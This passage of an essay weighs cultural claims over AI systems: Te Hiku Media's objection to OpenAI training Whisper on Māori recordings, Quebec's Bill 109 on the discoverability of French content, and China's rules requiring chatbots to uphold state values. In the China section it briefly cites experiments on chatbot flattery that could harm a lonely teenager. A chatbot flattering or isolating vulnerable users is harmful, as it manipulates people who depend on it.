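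If OpenAI had also paid everyone who uploaded a recording, most complaints about copyright would be settled, but Te Hiku would probably still object. Te Hiku Media describes itself as the guardian of its data and tools in its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*. On this view, a man who posts a video of his grandmother speaking at a funeral can't sign away her tribe's interest in it. Kukutai (2024) notes that New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told Business Day (2023) that data is "like our land and natural resources."

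Iceland's government, by comparison, gave OpenAI billions of words and asked it to use them, but nobody had spent generations trying to make Icelanders stop speaking Icelandic. New Zealand's governments did try to replace Māori with English, and the language declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950. Duncan and colleagues estimate that about 71,000 people now speak Māori very well. Te Hiku's licence cites this history as a reason not to open everything to everyone, because most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from free material. A company with thousands of engineers can do far more with an open archive than a radio station in Kaitāia can.

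So the objection draws on all three grounds, and past injustice best explains why Te Hiku wants control when Iceland wanted to be included. But OpenAI didn't suppress Māori. The strongest claims from that history are against the New Zealand state, which has met a small part of them. For example, Scoop reported a $13 million grant for Papa Reo in 2019. OpenAI has at most a duty not to take advantage of the effects of that suppression. It might breach this duty by taking, without permission, recordings that elders and volunteers made to help repair the damage the state had done.

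### An archive and a language

Te Hiku's right to decide is strongest over what it holds. Its licence bars people from using its software for surveillance, tracking, or building collections of Māori. Data that someone else sends through the software stays under that person's guardianship. Te Hiku can impose these conditions because it holds the software, without claiming to represent all Māori.

A right over every Māori sentence on the internet would be much broader, and the comparison with land supports it only weakly. A settler who fences off a valley keeps everyone else out, but Te Hiku could still use any recording OpenAI copied. The comparison fits the loss of control and profit better. If a free product from a large company draws users and funding away from Te Hiku, Māori may lose influence over how software handles their language.

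Te Hiku can base its standing as a claimant on the elders who asked it to build these tools and the five northern tribes it answers to. It can therefore speak credibly for the far north, but it is doubtful whether it can speak for a tribe in the South Island. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test recordings favour the northern dialect. The recordings also include 23 male and 14 female speakers, partly because men do most of the speaking at the gatherings where people switch naturally between Māori and English. A model tuned to those recordings could recognise men's speech better than women's.

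The headline numbers make the evidence about quality look clearer than it is. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, reports error rates of 38.5 per cent in Māori and 4.2 per cent in English for an improved version of the model. We can't compare the Māori figure with Te Hiku's 10 per cent, because they come from different tests. OpenAI used a public test called FLEURS, whose Māori recordings have only four speakers. Duncan and colleagues judged that two of the four pronounce the language poorly, and found beginners' mistakes in the sentences. As Te Hiku's model got better at recognising native speakers' speech, it got worse on FLEURS. Te Hiku keeps its test private to protect the community's control over it, so outsiders can't easily check the 10 per cent figure.

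A better argument for local control comes from a mistake Te Hiku caught. Northern speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakamua* for *whakamua*, which means "forward". A new version of the model had a lower overall error rate but began writing *haka mua*, which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish. They held back the release until they had fixed the problem, whereas a company that looked only at the overall error rate would have released the new version as it was.

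None of this shows that Whisper has made anyone's Māori worse. Te Hiku alleges that OpenAI took recordings without consent, and only OpenAI can show whose recordings it used. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell asked for a new version of Whisper trained without Māori. A Hugging Face employee replied that only OpenAI had the data, but that users could block Māori output. Blocking it would take captions away from a deaf Māori man who has no other tool, and OpenAI would still have the recordings. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku asked for much less, writing that his side didn't want access to the data, only to know what it was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it.

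OpenAI should answer him. For future models, it should also consult Māori and get consent before using an archive like Te Hiku's. A veto over the whole language would go too far, since it would restrict Māori too. A student in Dunedin should be able to record her grandparents and train a model on the recordings without asking Te Hiku. The claim depends on the right to decide, which Te Hiku has over its archive but not over all use of the language.

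Its control over that archive also depends on money. The Spinoff reported in 2026 that the national Māori radio network, which Te Hiku's chief executive chairs, was considering going to court over a possible loss of government funding for its stations.

### Quebec's law on finding French content

Quebec's legislators unanimously passed *Bill 109* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025) on 11 December 2025. It defines "discoverability" as how easily people can find something among other content, especially when they aren't looking for it. The law covers online video, music and other audio services such as Netflix and Spotify, along with makers of televisions and devices that connect to them. These companies must make it easy to set their menus to French. Televisions must also give access to certain public-interest or non-profit services that carry mostly French content.

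The government can then set the quantity or proportion of French content each service must offer and how the service must recommend it. A company can instead negotiate an agreement of up to four years, if the agreement would achieve at least as much as those rules. A company that disobeys an order from the minister faces a fine of 30,000 to 300,000 Canadian dollars, with higher fines for repeat offences, and each day counts as a separate offence.

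Most of this had not yet been put into practice when 2026 began. The law lets the government choose its starting date, and Blakes, a Canadian law firm, notes that regulations will fill in key details. In *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio* (2025), Cassels, another firm, says it expects the law to face legal scrutiny. One likely question is whether Quebec has the power to pass it, since Canadian courts have long treated broadcasting as a federal matter.

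The law covers AI only in part. It mentions AI once, in the preamble, where legislators declare that digital technologies should showcase human creativity. Its rules on recommendations would cover the software that chooses songs for a Spotify user. They probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot that suggests ten English songs to a teenager in Laval who wants music for a run, though the chatbot does the same job. If the chatbot can also open a streaming service and play the songs, its maker may count as giving access to that service. The government could extend the law by regulation, but nothing in the law covers how well a chatbot writes French or what moral advice it gives.

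### Why Quebec has a good case

The freedom argument does little to support Quebec's claim. Francophones who want a Québécois song can search for it by name, and those who prefer English songs have lost nothing. Quebec's interest is closer to Miller's shared good. People may value having songs that everyone at a wedding knows, yet each of them plays whatever the app offers. Legislators also say that what young people watch and hear affects their attachment to the Quebec nation.

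That second reason fits the law badly, because French-language content counts wherever it comes from. A service could meet its target largely with films from Paris, which would help the language but do little for anyone's attachment to Quebec.

The preamble calls Quebec "the most legitimate judge of the state of its language and culture". This is close to Margalit and Raz's reason for letting a group decide, and Quebec easily satisfies their conditions. It has an elected legislature and a French-speaking majority in its territory, and it can reverse the law at any time. The vote was unanimous, so the claim also passes the test of whether the opposition would have made the same request.

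The evidence of an effect is thinner. BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025) reports that the culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, said when he introduced the bill that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes." That may be true, but he would have to show that recommendations, and not just changing tastes, are responsible. The law will help to test this, because it requires the minister to report at least every three years on how people find and use French content, and companies to supply the figures. Researchers could compare francophones in Quebec with those in New Brunswick, who use the same apps without Quebec's rules.

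A rule about prominence needs only modest evidence in the meantime, because a listener can skip the song. A rule about proportions could restrict people more. If a service has 10,000 films, 500 of them in French, and must reach 10 per cent, it can add about 560 French films or drop 5,000 others. Dropping films might be cheaper, but it would leave everyone with less to watch. The government can avoid this by requiring a fixed number of French films instead of a percentage. It should also decide whether machine-made songs count, because a company could otherwise fill its quota quickly with thousands of them.

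### The Indigenous objection

Quebec is also home to First Nations and Inuit, whose languages are in far more danger than French. If Quebec argues that it is the best judge of French because French is its language, it must accept that the Innu are the best judges of Innu for the same reason. They have not consented to being part of a nation whose "only official and common language" is French, as the preamble puts it.

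Indigenous leaders made a similar argument against Bill 96, Quebec's broader language law of 2022. Some First Nations students go to school in English and their own language, so the new French requirements mean they must succeed in a third. In 2023 the Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador challenged parts of the law in court.

Bill 109 does exempt any platform whose main purpose is to offer Indigenous content, in an Indigenous language or in another language the community understands. But an Innu singer will also want listeners on Spotify, which isn't exempt. If Spotify had twenty places on its front page and had to give six to French songs, her song in Innu wouldn't count as French, so it would compete with all English-language pop for the other fourteen. The law is meant to protect a small language from a larger one, but it could make songs in Innu slightly harder to find.

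A defender of the law could reply that Spotify wouldn't have promoted an Innu song anyway. That is probably true, so the law won't do her much harm. But Quebec's complaint against Spotify is that indifference can make a language less visible. Legislators who consider this a serious wrong to French can't dismiss it as minor for Innu.

The government could fix this without changing the law, since it can make exceptions by regulation. It could reserve some places for Indigenous languages and let each nation decide what belongs there. The office that enforces the law can hold consultations but doesn't have to, and requiring it to consult Indigenous peoples would be better. Quebec has a good claim to make French easier to find, provided that it gives the peoples within its borders the same respect it demands from technology companies.

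### China's rules for chatbots

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values, and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, and requires developers to prevent discrimination.

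The Communist Party's official list of twelve core socialist values includes patriotism and harmony, but also freedom, equality and democracy. Few liberals would object to most of these words, but the important question is who decides what they mean.

When the agencies published the rules, they said that generative AI had brought new opportunities along with false information, privacy violations, and bias. The Measures also cite national security and the public interest as reasons. Apart from security, a European regulator could have given much the same reasons. Culture is only part of the official case, though it is more prominent in the newer rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that play a friend or a lover.

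Those newer rules took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest companies, planned to disable humanlike custom AI agents (South China Morning Post, 2026, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). Under the draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025, providers would have to use training data that reflects core socialist values and China's "excellent traditional culture". They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user threatens suicide.

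Enforcement starts before release, when a service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register. In 2024 guidance, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and to make sure it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. They also needed 500 questions that it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and culture, and it could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. So a company can't comply by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss China. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing companies' models themselves, with many questions about politics and President Xi Jinping.

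### Can a state that restricts dissent speak for a culture?

The rules protect some interests of individual people. A lonely fourteen-year-old may need protection from a chatbot that tells her she has no other friends, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery give some reason to worry about her. But improving the country's image, as the moon landing does in Margalit and Raz's example, may do nothing for its members.

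The right to decide isn't the main difficulty. China is a state, and states regulate products.

It is much harder to show that the government speaks for the Chinese people on the values in question. Its defenders can cite surveys in which more than 90 per cent of citizens say they support it. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found the same when they asked directly. They then hid individual answers by asking respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and compared the totals for lists with and without the sensitive statement. With this method, support for the Communist Party fell to between 50 and 70 per cent, and they think even that may be too high.

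That could still be a majority. But someone can support a government for building railways and still want to know what its soldiers did in Beijing in 1989. To learn whether people want chatbots to avoid the subject, one would have to let them discuss it. We can't ask whether the opposition would make the same request, because the law gives opposition parties no way to win power. The rules make the problem worse by keeping chatbots from repeating criticism of the government, which leaves people with one fewer way to find out that others share their doubts.

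The government can still do its people's culture some good. If it paid to digitise Song dynasty poetry, readers would benefit even though nobody had voted for it, and anyone could check that they had. But we would have to take the government's word for what its people believe, and its word is weak evidence here because it punishes those who contradict it.

It also has a reason to leave out parts of the culture. In 1566 the official Hai Rui sent the emperor a memorial accusing him of neglecting his duties, and Chinese people still admire him for it. A chatbot forbidden to harm the country's image could tell his story but could not write a similar memorial about the present government.

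The government also rules peoples who may not see its "national unity" as their own. In 2020, Mongol parents in Inner Mongolia kept their children home from school because the authorities were replacing Mongolian with Mandarin in several subjects. A rule against undermining unity could stop a chatbot from explaining the parents' side, and so might protect Mandarin by helping to silence Mongolian speakers.

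A defender could answer that every developer puts values into its models, as the Swiss did openly with their charter. That is true, and the Chinese rules are at least public. But a Swiss citizen can call the charter foolish in a newspaper or download the model and retrain it, while a Chinese company can't legally offer the public a version without the political limits.

Approval before release is a veto that mainly restricts what users may learn, so it would need very strong evidence even if the claimant were beyond reproach. Officials have given reasons to worry about false information, but no evidence that open discussion of Chinese history harms Chinese culture. The Measures also require providers to keep records of users who do something illegal with the service and report them to the authorities. Because China treats some political speech as a crime, this could include someone who asks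 for help with a petition.

Whether the claim succeeds therefore depends on who makes it. It fails as a claim on behalf of a people's culture, and the political restrictions would also fail at the last step because they limit basic liberties. The break after two hours and the human response to suicidal users can still be justified, because the case for them doesn't depend on anyone speaking for the Chinese people, and a cosmopolitan could recommend them everywhere.

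### The three answers side by side

| | Te Hiku Media | Quebec | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Keeping and reviving Māori after suppression | A shared stock of songs and films in French | Safety of users, mixed with protection of the state |
| Right to decide | Strong over its archive, weak over all Māori speech | Strong, subject to federal law | Ordinary power of a state to regulate |
| Claimant | Answers to five tribes, not to all Māori | Elected legislature, unanimous vote | Government that people can't freely contradict |
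| Evidence | Good on local errors; only OpenAI knows whose recordings it used | Thin, but the law requires regular reports | Some on dependence, none that open debate harms the culture |
| Form | Licence, disclosure, consultation, consent for archives | Legal duties on streaming services and device makers | Approval before release, required refusals |
| Limits | Must leave other Māori free to build their own tools | Must make room for Indigenous languages | Breached by the political restrictions |
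| Verdict | Good claim to be told and asked, no veto over the language | Good claim, if the regulations respect Indigenous peoples | Fails as a cultural claim; some user protections stand on their own |
| Turns on | Right to decide | Limits | Claimant |
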